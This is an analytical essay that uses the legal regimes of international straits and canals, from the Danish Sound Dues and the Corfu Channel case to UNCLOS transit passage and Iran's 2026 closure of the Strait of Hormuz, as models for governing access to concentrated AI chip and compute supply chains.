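# Strait and canal regimes as models for governing AI compute chokepoints

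## What is a chokepoint, and why compare a strait with a chip factory?

Since the nineteenth century, governments have argued, mostly about water, over whether a state can control something everyone needs and still guarantee others access to it. A few states border the world's narrow straits or own the land that ship canals cut through, and much of the world's trade has to pass them. Wars and long negotiations produced rules about who may sail through and on what terms. Artificial intelligence now poses a version of the same problem. Training and running large AI systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and a few firms in even fewer countries design and make those chips and own the buildings where they run. The United States already restricts who may buy the most powerful chips, and no treaty gives anyone a right to them.

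The rules for straits and canals are worth studying because states have tested them in world wars, in the nationalisation of a canal and, in 2026, in the closure of the Strait of Hormuz after war broke out with Iran. Access to AI chips has no comparable history, so anyone designing rules for it has to draw on experience from elsewhere.

### What counts as a chokepoint

A chokepoint, in the older sense of the word, is a narrow sea passage. The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is 21 miles across at its narrowest, and in 2023 it carried 20 to 21 million barrels of oil a day, about a fifth of world consumption. *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood 2026), a Wilson Center paper, extends the term to all "concentrated points of passage or dependency through which wider systems must move", where a disruption does damage well beyond the point where it occurs. Under that definition,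 a payment network or a factory can be a chokepoint.

Wood also warns against using the word too broadly. A shortage of skilled workers can hold back a whole economy, but it usually doesn't block a larger system at any single point, so Wood calls it a capacity gap. Wood applies this test inconsistently, listing drought and water scarcity as a category of chokepoint although a lack of water is often as spread out as a lack of engineers. When drought cuts traffic through the Panama Canal, the canal is the chokepoint and the drought is what disrupts it. The stricter reading suits AI better because almost every input is scarce, but only some come from one place. A chokepoint is a concentrated place or supplier that a much wider system must pass through or depend on.

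Taiwan's chip industry easily qualifies as a chokepoint. By Wood's figures, Taiwan has roughly 60 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking capacity and makes more than 90 per cent of advanced chips. A new leading-edge chip factory, or fab, costs tens of billions of dollars and needs machines, engineers and suppliers that took decades to assemble, so a customer who loses access cannot simply build a replacement.

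That is why analysts have begun to compare Taiwan with the Gulf. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (April 2026), published while the Strait of Hormuz was shut, argues that a loss of chips would be harder to absorb than a loss of oil. Countries cannot stockpile chips as easily, and a manufacturer that changes its chip supplier may have to alter its software and recertify the product. The article cites a Bloomberg forecast that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would cut world output by 5 per cent, and a war between China and the United States by nearly 10 per cent. Both figures are for hypothetical events and include more than the loss of chips. The Taiwan Strait is also one of the busiest shipping lanes in the world, so a blockade would close a maritime chokepoint as well as a factory one.

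### Watching and cutting off

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) used the term "weaponized interdependence" to explain how concentrated systems become weapons, though the people who build them seldom intend this. Networks for money, information and goods tend to develop hubs because newcomers join where others already are, large operators have lower costs, and central firms learn faster than their rivals. Once a hub exists, leaving it is difficult unless everyone else leaves too. The state with legal authority over the hub then gains two powers that it did not have to build.

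A state that controls a hub can learn who is sending what to whom. Farrell and Newman call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers can see everyone. The state can also limit or punish other people's use of the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it brings. This definition is useful because a state may get what it wants without cutting anyone off, since users know that it could.

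To have these powers, a state needs not only the right location but also laws and agencies that can compel the firm running the hub. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States and its allies can both watch the main bank messaging network and exclude others from it, provided they agree. The United States can also watch the internet, because so much traffic and so many large companies fall under its jurisdiction, but it lacks the domestic institutions to demand that another country be cut off. A second limit is that rivals can look for alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the submarine cables that carried the world's commercial messages and planned to use them against its enemies, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

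Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work on interdependence Farrell and Newman were answering, expected the advantage to fade. They thought that dependence runs in both directions, that several hubs are possible, and that gaps in the network fill in over time. Farrell and Newman concede that networks may change in the long run but argue that they reinforce themselves over the short and medium term.

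Compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, suits both kinds of pressure unusually well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts compute, which is physical, with data and algorithms, the other technical inputs, which anyone can copy and share. A large AI project needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it and measure its capacity. A seller can also withhold chips much more easily than an algorithm that has already spread. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors would do better to track chips from the fab onwards than to search for secret data centres, because the supply chain is so narrow. Sastry and colleagues also note several limits to governing AI through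 compute. Some dangerous specialised systems need little of it, better algorithms get more out of each chip, and controls give buyers a reason to smuggle.

### From a chip design to a rented computer

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that AI needs. The leading designer is NVIDIA, an American company that leaves the manufacturing to others. In the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, NVIDIA took $107.6 billion from data-centre customers, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. China's main alternative is Huawei. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in its collection *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026. NVIDIA is not the only source of AI chips, though. Epoch AI also finds that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to chips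 it designs itself.

Engineers cannot draw billions of transistors by hand, so every chip designer depends on specialised software. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, lead that market, and Siemens of Germany owns the third large supplier.

Lithography machines then print the circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells machines that use it. Sastry and colleagues list lithography, chip design and fabrication as steps dominated by a few actors.

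ASML's biggest customers are the fabs. Most AI chips come from foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and the largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Counterpoint Research (2026) gives TSMC 75 per cent of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung of South Korea at 6 per cent and SMIC of China at 5. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5 per cent for the previous quarter, close to Counterpoint's 73, so the estimate looks solid. It measures revenue from chips of every sort, including cheap ones for cars and household goods, and TSMC's share of AI chips is higher. According to Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, almost all the computing power behind AI models comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan. Google designs its own chips but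 also relies on TSMC to make the most sophisticated ones.

A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so AI chips sit beside high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed the processor very quickly. Three firms make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research (2026) puts their shares for the second quarter of 2026 at 50 per cent for SK hynix, 33 for Samsung and 18 for the American firm Micron (the figures are rounded). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from this memory in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred the numbers from export statistics, so they are rough. Which of the two leads matters less to a government than to a customer, because both firms are South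 Korean and together they hold more than four-fifths of the market. China already depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's by 2028 if it cannot get any.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks on one base, close enough together to exchange data at full speed. TSMC leads here as well, with its CoWoS process, so a chip can depend on the company for both fabrication and packaging. According to Counterpoint, demand for advanced packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026, even as TSMC added capacity.

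Finished chips go into data centres, and at this stage the concentration moves to the United States. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were there in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Epoch AI calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world total is now about 20 million times the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, the chip usually used as the unit of comparison.

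Most people who use AI chips rent time on them from a cloud provider, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, again all American, lead that business. The 71 per cent figure overstates how tightly these firms control rental, because it includes Meta and the many chips that owners keep for their own work. Customers can also try another cloud provider if one turns them away, an option that companies lack when TSMC turns them away.

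Most of these shares have risen over the past two years, as Farrell and Newman would predict. TSMC's share of the foundry market rose from 65 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 75 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and the five big owners' share of AI compute rose from 63 per cent to 71 over 2024 and 2025. SK hynix's share of memory fell from 64 per cent to 50 in a year, but the business it lost went to one of the same two rivals. Two years is a short test, and the foundry figures partly reflect rising prices during a boom. Still, there is little sign so far of the evening-out that Keohane and Nye expected.

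The chain also runs through several countries in sequence. A refusal by the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea alone would stall the supply of new chips, so a promise of access holds only if all of them keep it.

### Holders, users and four tests

An access regime is the set of rules on who may use a chokepoint, on what terms, and what its holder may refuse or charge. The holder has the coast, the canal or the fab, and wants security, income and some say over what goes through. The users want assurance that they will still have access next year. User states are users that are countries, or firms and laboratories that belong to them. The gatekeeper is whichever state or firm decides in practice who gets access, and it is not always the legal holder. For example, TSMC owns its fabs, but American export rules can stop it from selling the chips they make.

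Any access regime, for ships or for chips, has to settle four things:

1. Who may pass?
2. What may the holder charge?
3. When may the holder stop passage?
4. Who judges disputes?

The law of the sea, the Montreux Convention on the Turkish Straits and the arrangements at Suez and Panama answer these questions differently. The questions apply fairly easily to compute. Who may pass becomes which countries and companies may buy chips, and whether those that may not buy them may rent them. Chips already have a market price, so the second question is about what governments require on top of it, which may be a tax or a report on what the chips are for. The third question is usually the hardest to answer in writing, because holders want a broad exception for their own security, and a broad enough exception makes the guarantee meaningless.

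The tests also apply outside shipping, as with SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in the 1970s as a private cooperative with headquarters near Brussels, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In the 1990s it refused to admit La Poste, the French postal operator, saying it was not a traditional bank. The European Commission found in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopoly position, and SWIFT had to open its membership. The dispute was about who could use the network, and the Commission had the authority to decide it. Farrell and Newman observe that the open rules brought in still more institutions and left them more dependent on the network. The rules did not settle when a user could be shut out, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that the European Union had placed under sanctions.

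La Poste won because the Commission could give SWIFT orders. A state that controls a strait or chip licences rarely answers to a body with that power, so users must either persuade the state to let a judge settle disputes or accept the state's own interpretation of the rules.

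## How does the law of the sea keep straits open?

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea keeps straits open by barring the states that border them from charging for passage or refusing it. A strait state keeps sovereignty over the water off its coast and may regulate the ships that cross it. Governments had no general rule for straits before the convention. For more than four hundred years, merchant ships had to pay the king of Denmark to enter the Baltic Sea, until the trading nations paid Denmark to abolish the toll in 1857.

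### Buying out the Sound Dues

Three channels through Danish waters join the North Sea to the Baltic. The shortest, the Sound, narrows to four kilometres at Elsinore, and from about 1430 Danish kings made merchant ships stop there and pay a toll. The trading towns of the Hanseatic League objected that the Sound was a free and open stream. King Erik answered that many lesser princes took tolls in their own territories. Bruel (1947) explains in *International Straits* that people of the time thought of the strait as the king's property, so ships needed his permission and he could set conditions. Denmark also maintained lighthouses and buoys, but Yeneroğlu and Kınlı (2021) find in *The United States and International Straits* that it claimed the toll as a sovereign right, and that in the nineteenth century only a small part of the money went on upkeep.

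Denmark's property argument for the Sound dues weakened in 1658, when it lost the eastern shore of the Sound to Sweden. By then the argument mattered less, because England, the Emperor Charles V and the Hanseatic towns had recognised the dues in treaties.

Britain paid roughly £70,000 a year in dues in the 1850s, according to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament. Witnesses before a parliamentary committee estimated the toll's total cost at £200,000 to £300,000, because ships also paid agents and lost time at an exposed anchorage where some dragged their anchors and sank. Yeneroğlu and Kınlı note that the compulsory stop also served Russia as a police check on who was entering the Baltic. This was an early case of the surveillance power that Farrell and Newman describe in modern networks.

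The United States ended Denmark's dues on ships passing through the Sound, though it paid only about 2 per cent of them. Its diplomats argued from 1848 that because the seas on either side of the strait were free to all, the channel between them must be free too. Washington then gave notice that it would end its commercial treaty with Denmark in April 1856, after which American captains could be expected to refuse payment. Denmark could not quietly exempt them, because its treaties promised other countries the best terms it gave anyone. So it invited the powers to a conference on the price of abolishing the dues, and left its right to levy them off the agenda. The Americans stayed away because they feared that attending would imply that the right existed, and that other states might then demand tolls at Gibraltar, Messina or the Dardanelles.

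Denmark first asked for 60 million rix-dollars, then 35 million. On 14 March 1857 the powers signed a treaty in Copenhagen that set the sum at 30,476,325. Each country's share was based on how much its trade had been paying.

| Payer | Rix-dollars | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10,126,855 | 33% |
| Russia | 9,739,993 | 32% |
| Prussia | 4,440,027 | 15% |
| France | 1,219,003 | 4% |
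| Eleven other states | 4,950,447 | 16% |

Britain's share was £1,125,206. The treaty total fell short of 35 million by about £500,000, the amount one member of Parliament said the absent countries would have owed. The United States paid 717,829 rix-dollars under a separate treaty a month later, in the same proportion as everyone else. Bruel cites a calculation that Denmark received about sixteen years' worth of revenue.

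It is not entirely clear whether the buyers had recognised Denmark's right to the dues. Mohamed (2026) argues in *Buying Out a Toll, or Paying One* that the powers framed the purchase so that nobody could read the money as recognition. That fits the United States but not Britain, whose Chancellor of the Exchequer told the Commons that old treaties bound the country to accept the dues as legal. The treaty described the payment as compensation for what Denmark was giving up and taking on, so each government could keep its own opinion on the right. Bruel thinks Denmark did well out of the sale, since it presumably never had the right and would soon have lost the income anyway.

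In return the king gave up every charge on passing ships and cargoes and promised that no ship would "under any pretext whatsoever" have to stop. He also agreed to maintain the lights and buoys at his own expense and to offer optional pilotage at the same moderate price to Danes and foreigners. The promise of free passage also covered ships of countries that had not signed. Some members of Parliament resented paying for other people's shipping, but Denmark could hardly have kept a customs post at Elsinore for the few who hadn't paid.

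### The Corfu Channel case

The Copenhagen treaty covered one group of straits and was mainly about money. After the Second World War, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, considered whether a state bordering a strait could turn ships away altogether.

The Corfu Channel runs between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. In May 1946 an Albanian battery fired toward two British cruisers there, and Albania insisted that foreign ships needed its permission to enter its waters. On 22 October Britain sent two cruisers and two destroyers through without asking. Both destroyers struck mines; 45 men died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's express wishes and cut 22 mines from their moorings.

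In the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the ICJ ruled partly against each side. By 11 votes to 5, it held Albania responsible for the mine explosions that struck British warships in the channel. The judges could not establish who had laid the mines, but the work must have taken at least two hours within sight of Albanian lookouts, and Albania had warned nobody. By 14 votes to 2, they held that the warships' October passage was lawful, even though Britain had sent them partly to assert its right of passage. Because of its tensions with Greece, Albania could have regulated passage through the channel, but it could not prohibit it or require ships to ask permission first. The judges held unanimously that Britain's minesweeping had violated Albanian sovereignty, since the right to sail through a strait did not include a right to police it.

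Innocent passage is the old right to cross another state's territorial sea without harming its peace or security. Along an ordinary coast, a state may suspend this right temporarily for security reasons. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a coastal state could not prohibit innocent passage in peacetime through a strait that joins two parts of the high seas and carries international traffic. The strait did not have to be busy or the only route available. A 1958 convention banned states from suspending innocent passage through such straits and extended the ban to straits that lead into another country's territorial sea.

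### Wider seas in exchange for open straits

Non-suspendable innocent passage might have been enough if the territorial sea had stayed narrow. For a long time most maritime powers recognised only a three-mile territorial sea, so any strait more than six miles wide had a strip of high seas down the middle where ships needed no right of passage. By the early 1970s many coastal states wanted twelve miles, which would have removed that strip from every strait up to 24 miles wide, including Hormuz.

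A twelve-mile limit that left only innocent passage through straits would have restricted merchant ships little but navies a great deal, because in innocent passage submarines must surface and show their flag, and aircraft have no right to fly over. The United States and the Soviet Union, which both hid nuclear missiles in submarines, therefore took the same side. In 1971 the United States proposed that ships and aircraft crossing a strait should have the same freedom as on the high seas, and the Soviet Union made a similar proposal a year later. Nandan and Anderson (1990), who had been at the talks for Fiji and Britain respectively, report in *Straits Used for International Navigation* that many delegations would accept the twelve-mile limit only if it came with a satisfactory rule for straits.

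Several strait states resisted. Malaysia, Morocco, Oman and Yemen wanted innocent passage to apply in straits, with some modifications, and Spain and Iran took much the same position. In 1974 Britain proposed a compromise, a new right of "transit passage" that was broader than innocent passage but narrower than high-seas freedom. In the spring of 1975 a private group under Fijian and British chairmen turned the proposal into draft articles in just over three weeks. Fourteen delegations attended its first meeting, including Denmark, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and the Soviet Union were not members, but the group consulted them. The text changed little afterward, and the full conference accepted it as part of the settlement on maritime limits.

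### What Part III requires

The resulting rules are in the twelve articles of Part III, the United Nations' *Straits Used for International Navigation*. Article 34 preserves the strait state's sovereignty over the water, the seabed and the air above it, subject to the right of passage. Part III does not apply to straits that have an equally convenient route through open water (Article 36), or to straits with long-standing treaties of their own, such as the Turkish Straits, the best-known case. Denmark claims the treaty exception for its own straits because of the 1857 treaty, although Bruel quotes an earlier Danish government as saying that the treaty had put them under the general rules.

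Article 37 reserves the strongest protection for straits that connect one part of the high seas, or of an exclusive economic zone, with another. An exclusive economic zone is the belt up to 200 nautical miles from shore where a state controls fishing and minerals but ships sail freely. Under Article 38, "all ships and aircraft", including warships, have a right of transit passage through these straits that "shall not be impeded". Transit must be "continuous and expeditious", though a ship may also use the strait to call at a port on its shores.

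Ships have duties in return. Under Article 39, they must not delay, must not threaten the strait states, must follow international rules on safety and pollution, and must do only what is incident to their "normal modes" of transit. Naval lawyers cite that phrase to argue that submarines may stay submerged, since they normally travel under water. Under Article 40, ships in transit may not do research or survey work without the strait states' authorisation.

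Strait states keep some power to regulate, but they share it. Under Article 41 they may set sea lanes and traffic schemes, but must first refer the plan to the competent international body. In practice this is the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. The IMO can adopt only what the strait states agree to, so neither can impose a route alone. Article 42 limits strait states' laws on transit to four subjects: traffic safety, pollution, fishing, and the loading or unloading of goods and people in breach of customs or immigration rules. Their pollution laws can only apply international standards. No law may discriminate among foreign ships "in form or in fact", or in practice hamper transit. This also rules out a safety regulation that ends up stopping only one country's tankers. Warships are immune from enforcement, but their flag state is responsible for any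 damage they cause.

Under Article 43, user states and strait states "should by agreement cooperate" on navigational aids and on preventing pollution, but the word "should" means that nobody has to contribute. Under Article 44, by contrast, strait states must not hamper transit and may never suspend it. They must also publicise any danger they know of, which Albania had failed to do.

Article 45 keeps the older right of innocent passage for two kinds of strait, and the strait state cannot suspend it in either. The first kind lies between a state's mainland and its own island, where ships have a good route on the island's seaward side, as at Messina. The second leads only into another state's territorial sea.

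Article 26, in Part II of the Convention (United Nations, 1982), bars coastal states from charging foreign ships merely for passing through the territorial sea. They may charge for specific services to a particular ship, at the same rate for everyone. In the seventeenth century, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius likewise accepted moderate tolls that covered the cost of keeping traffic safe but rejected tolls for passage alone. Mohamed argues that strait states have even less room to charge where transit passage applies, because the closed list in Article 42 does not include charges.

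A pilot who boards a tanker clearly provides it with a service. A lighthouse, or a patrol that protects any passing ship, is harder to classify. Golchin and Sadat Meidani say in *Rethinking the Hormuz Toll Debate* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the boundary in Article 26 is not fully clear. Iran's attempt in 2026 to charge ships in the Strait of Hormuz has given states a reason to argue about it.

### Do the rules reach countries that never joined?

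Iran signed the Convention in 1982 but has not ratified it, and the United States has not joined. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, unless its rules have also become custom. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. Custom binds all states, with a possible exception for a "persistent objector", a state that openly opposed the rule while it was forming and never stopped.

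Iran has argued since 1982 that transit passage was part of a package deal, so a state that has not accepted the Convention's obligations cannot claim that right. It repeated the point to Washington in a 1987 exchange of notes, according to an Atlantic Council article. Iran's own laws, from the maritime code of 1964 to the amendments of 2012, recognise only innocent passage in Hormuz, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. Iran Daily, a state newspaper, adds that even if transit passage is now customary law, Iran has objected persistently enough to be exempt.

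The United States holds that every state has a right of transit passage, which rests on long practice. Chatham House's *The Strait of Hormuz, shipping, and law* (2026) calls this view correct and notes that the US Navy has sailed through contested waters, including Hormuz, under a programme dating from 1979. The U.S. Army War College cites scholars who rely on the wide acceptance of the Convention and the consistent practice of user states.

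Fortune (2026) reports that scholars are split on whether transit passage is customary law, and that specialists in the law of the sea tend to think it is not. It counts only a handful of governments, including Britain, France and Australia, that share the American view that it is. Naval practice is also weaker evidence for that view than it looks. A destroyer that crosses Hormuz without asking permission is doing something that the Corfu judgment already allowed. Only aircraft overhead and submerged submarines exercise the new right, and submarines do so in secret, so their crossings are poor evidence of a public custom. On this evidence, Iran has the stronger argument about transit passage.

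Even if Iran's persistent-objector claim succeeds, it gives Iran less than it wants. The claim is directed at transit passage, a rule from the 1970s, but the ban on prohibiting innocent passage through straits comes from a 1949 judgment of the International Court of Justice. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, holds that Iran and Oman need not grant transit passage to everyone but cannot suspend innocent passage for peaceful ships. Just Security, an American legal journal, likewise points to the Court's rejection of Albania's demand for prior authorisation. An oil tanker therefore has a right to pass in peacetime on either reading. The dispute mostly affects military passage, along with how much a strait state may regulate and whether it may judge which ships are innocent.

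### Who pays for a safe strait?

Free passage leaves strait states with costs they have no obvious way to recover. The problem is worst in the Straits of Malacca and Singapore, the main route between the Indian Ocean and East Asia, where heavy traffic passes through narrow and partly shallow channels. Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore bear the risk of collisions and oil spills, while much of the cargo is bound for China, Japan or South Korea.

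In 2007 the three states set up the Cooperative Mechanism with the IMO's support, the first serious attempt to put Article 43 into practice. It has a forum where they meet user states and the shipping industry, a committee that matches donors to projects, and a fund for lights, buoys and beacons. Japan was an early supporter, and its shipping interests had been paying for navigational aids there since the late 1960s. China and South Korea have also contributed. The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, offered to cover up to a third of the fund's costs in its first years.

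Contributions to the Mechanism are voluntary, and a ship whose country gives nothing passes on the same terms as any other. Because no ship pays for passage, the Mechanism complies with Article 26, but it also invites free riding. Under the 1857 treaty, users made a one-time settlement in proportion to their trade, and Denmark was legally bound to keep the lights burning. The Malacca states, by contrast, have to ask again whenever they need money. Golchin and Sadat Meidani nonetheless see the Mechanism as a model for Hormuz, where a voluntary fund could give the strait states some income without conceding a right to charge. Iran would have to accept far less than a toll would raise.

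### The four tests

The Convention is unusually clear that ships and aircraft of any flag may pass through straits, and that strait states may not charge them for passage. Like Denmark, these states were compensated in advance, but with wider territorial seas rather than money.

The third test, when the holder may stop passage, has a clear answer only in peacetime. Part III has no security exception, but it also has no rule for a strait state at war, and the Court's 1949 ruling referred to "time of peace". The Copenhagen treaty had no rule for war either. Bruel argues that Denmark, if it went to war, could still stop and search merchant ships in its own waters, because a state would hardly have given up such a power without saying so. He also argues that a neutral Denmark had to let them through. Denmark's conduct in the First World War supports this second point. It stayed neutral and kept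 the Sound and the Belts open to merchant ships, though it closed them to the warships of the countries fighting.

The regime is weakest at settling disputes. The Convention obliges its members to accept a court or arbitration in many disputes, but members can opt out for military activities, and non-members are outside the system. Mohamed concludes that no court can hear the dispute over Iran's charges. In the Corfu case, Albania objected to the proceedings, and the Court reached a judgment only because Britain and Albania later agreed on the questions it should answer. The Court set compensation at £843,947, and Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

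## What happened when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran, and within hours Iranian forces were warning ships by radio that none could pass the Strait of Hormuz. The Convention gave shipowners little help because it has no rule for a strait state at war. The war has not ended. As of early December, oil exports from the Gulf are back above four-fifths of their pre-war level, but many tankers cross with their position signals off to avoid attack, and Iran still claims the right to decide who passes.

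### From the first warnings to the failed truce

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of Iran's armed forces that patrols the strait, issued the warnings by radio. Traffic fell by about 70 per cent almost at once, and just after midnight on 2 March no tanker in the strait was broadcasting its position. Accounts differ on the date of the closure because it came in steps. The warnings went out on 28 February, a Guard official confirmed the closure on 2 March, and on 4 March Iran announced it publicly and threatened to attack any ship that tried to cross.

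Iran soon made exceptions for countries it considered friendly. On 5 March the Guard announced that the strait was shut only to ships from the United States, Israel and their Western allies, and captains began broadcasting their nationality. One bulk carrier crossed that day while signalling "CHINA OWNER". On 26 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, named China, Russia, India, Iraq and Pakistan as countries whose ships could pass. Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines negotiated permission for themselves. The Convention forbids this kind of discrimination by flag and owner. Permission also did not guarantee safe passage. On 18 April Iranian gunboats fired on an Indian supertanker that had clearance to cross, and four days later the Guard seized a Greek-owned container ship that also had clearance.

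A ceasefire on 8 April was supposed to reopen the strait, but peace talks in Islamabad failed, and on 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports. Iran declared the strait open on 17 April and shut it again the next day because the blockade continued. The IMO reported on 21 April that about 20,000 seafarers and 2,000 ships could not leave the Gulf.

On 17 June President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war and both closures. The US military announced the next day that it had lifted its blockade. Some chronologies wrongly date the end of the blockade to 29 May, but American aircraft were still disabling tankers in the Gulf of Oman on 10 June.

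The truce broke down within weeks. On 20 June Iran said it had closed the strait again, citing Israeli strikes on Lebanon. Five days later, an attack on a container ship led the IMO to pause a plan to evacuate 11,000 seafarers. After attacks on three more ships in early July, one of them a Qatari gas carrier, Trump declared the deal over, and the US resumed its blockade on 14 July. Bloomberg's *Iran, Oman Agree to Share Strait of Hormuz Revenue* (2026) dates the end of the ceasefire to August, when its 60-day term ran out, but by then the two sides had been fighting for a month.

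### Why a few attacks were enough

Iran never had to block the channel physically. By 25 August the IMO had confirmed 68 incidents in the Gulf and neighbouring waters, or one every 2.6 days, according to AFP's *Six months of war* (2026). Estimates of pre-war traffic range from about 90 ships a day to the 138 given in EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). If ships had kept sailing at those rates, between one in 230 and one in 360 crossings would have had an incident. Iran would presumably have attacked more often if it had had more targets, but even those odds are bad when a missile could hit a ship with 20 people on board.

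Defending ships in the strait takes far more resources than attacking them. Iran used fast boats, drones, missiles and mines, and it jammed satellite navigation. Early in the war, planners estimated that seven or eight destroyers could escort only three or four merchant ships a day. Mines take especially little effort to use, because they deter ships for as long as anyone believes they are there. In late August Trump said that the mines were gone, and US officials said contractors had dealt with more than 100 suspected ones. Iran replied that only its own officials knew where the mines were. The head of the IMO had said the week before that nobody had confirmed their removal.

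Insurers then made the strait unusable for most owners, although it was still open in law. Owners pay an extra premium each time a ship enters a war zone. In the days before the first strikes, that premium rose from 0.125 per cent of the ship's insured value to between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent, or from $125,000 to as much as $400,000 for a tanker insured for $100 million. By 9 March rates had risen four- to sixfold in a week. From 5 March insurers also withdrew protection and indemnity cover, which pays for injured crew, pollution and wrecks, and which ships normally cannot trade without. In practice insurers controlled passage as much as the Guard did, though they had no say over Iran's policy.

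Oil prices rose immediately. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, passed $100 a barrel on 8 March for the first time in four years and peaked at $126. Dubai crude, a benchmark for Gulf oil, reached a record $166 on 19 March. Tankers could not collect the oil and storage was filling up, so by 12 March the Gulf Arab states had cut production by at least 10 million barrels a day. Rich countries released 400 million barrels from their emergency reserves, about four days of world consumption.

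### How the oil got out again

Pipelines from three countries could together carry about nine million barrels a day around the strait, less than half of what normally went through it. Saudi Arabia sent more oil west by pipeline to the Red Sea port of Yanbu, the United Arab Emirates used its line to Fujairah on the Gulf of Oman, and Iraq had a pipeline to Turkey. Drones also hit the Omani ports of Duqm and Salalah in March, both outside the strait, and the London insurance market added the waters around Oman to its high-risk list.

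After the truce failed, traffic through the strait reached its low point in August. Crossings nearly stopped on August 14 after attacks on two more ships (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*). On August 24, trackers counted only two tankers, the fewest commodity ships in a day since early May (Reuters, 2026, *Commodity Vessel Transits Through Strait of Hormuz Hit Three-Month Low, Data Shows*).

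Oil began to move through the strait in September. The US Navy had abandoned open escorts after two days in May but kept moving ships quietly. By autumn it was escorting a growing number of tankers along the Omani side, away from Iran's coast. The Emirati state oil company began using shuttle tankers to carry crude to the Gulf of Oman, where it transferred the cargo to larger ships. Money also drew shipowners back. MarineLink's *Strait of Hormuz Ship Attacks Reach New High in October* (2026) reports freight rates of more than $1 million a day and steep discounts on oil loaded inside the Gulf.

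Iran answered with more attacks. The IMO had counted 151 incidents by 3 December, according to *IMO Confirms More Than 150 Ship Incidents as Attacks Surge* (Schuler, 2026). That means 83 incidents in the 100 days after 25 August, against 68 in the six months before. At least 26 people had died by early December, and by late October the attacks had damaged more than 30 supertankers, about 3.5 per cent of the world's fleet. The true number of attacks is probably higher, because the IMO believes that "shadow fleet" ships, which carry sanctioned oil and hide their ownership, tend not to report them (Shehadi, 2026, *Attacks on ships in Strait of Hormuz*). Martin Kelly of Orbital Risk Intelligence, a security firm, thinks Iran changed its strategy as its grip loosened. If so, the increase in attacks was a sign that Iran had lost some control over the strait.

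Estimates of how far traffic has recovered depend on what is measured. The Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval body that advises shipping, counts vessels with their transponders on. Kpler and Vortexa, companies that track cargoes, estimate how much oil is shipped. The November figures are Vortexa's, as reported in Reuters' *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026).

| Measure | Period | Amount | Share of pre-war level |
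|---|---|---|---|
| Ships crossing with transponders on | Early December | About 8 a day | 6% |
| Oil through the strait, including offshore transfers | Mid-October | 14 million barrels a day | 82% |
| Oil exports of seven Gulf states | 1–25 November | 18.4 million barrels a day | 83% |
| Crude oil and condensate only | 1–25 November | 14.4 million barrels a day | 88% |
| Refined fuels only | 1–25 November | 4 million barrels a day | About 67% |

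Most of the gap between 6 and 83 per cent comes from tankers that hide their movements. The export figures also include Oman, whose main oil ports lie outside the strait. November exports were about a million barrels a day below October's, but Bloomberg's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026), which also uses Vortexa data, found more tankers in the strait itself. Both findings can be true because exports by other routes may have fallen. Vortexa also expects to revise its November total upward.

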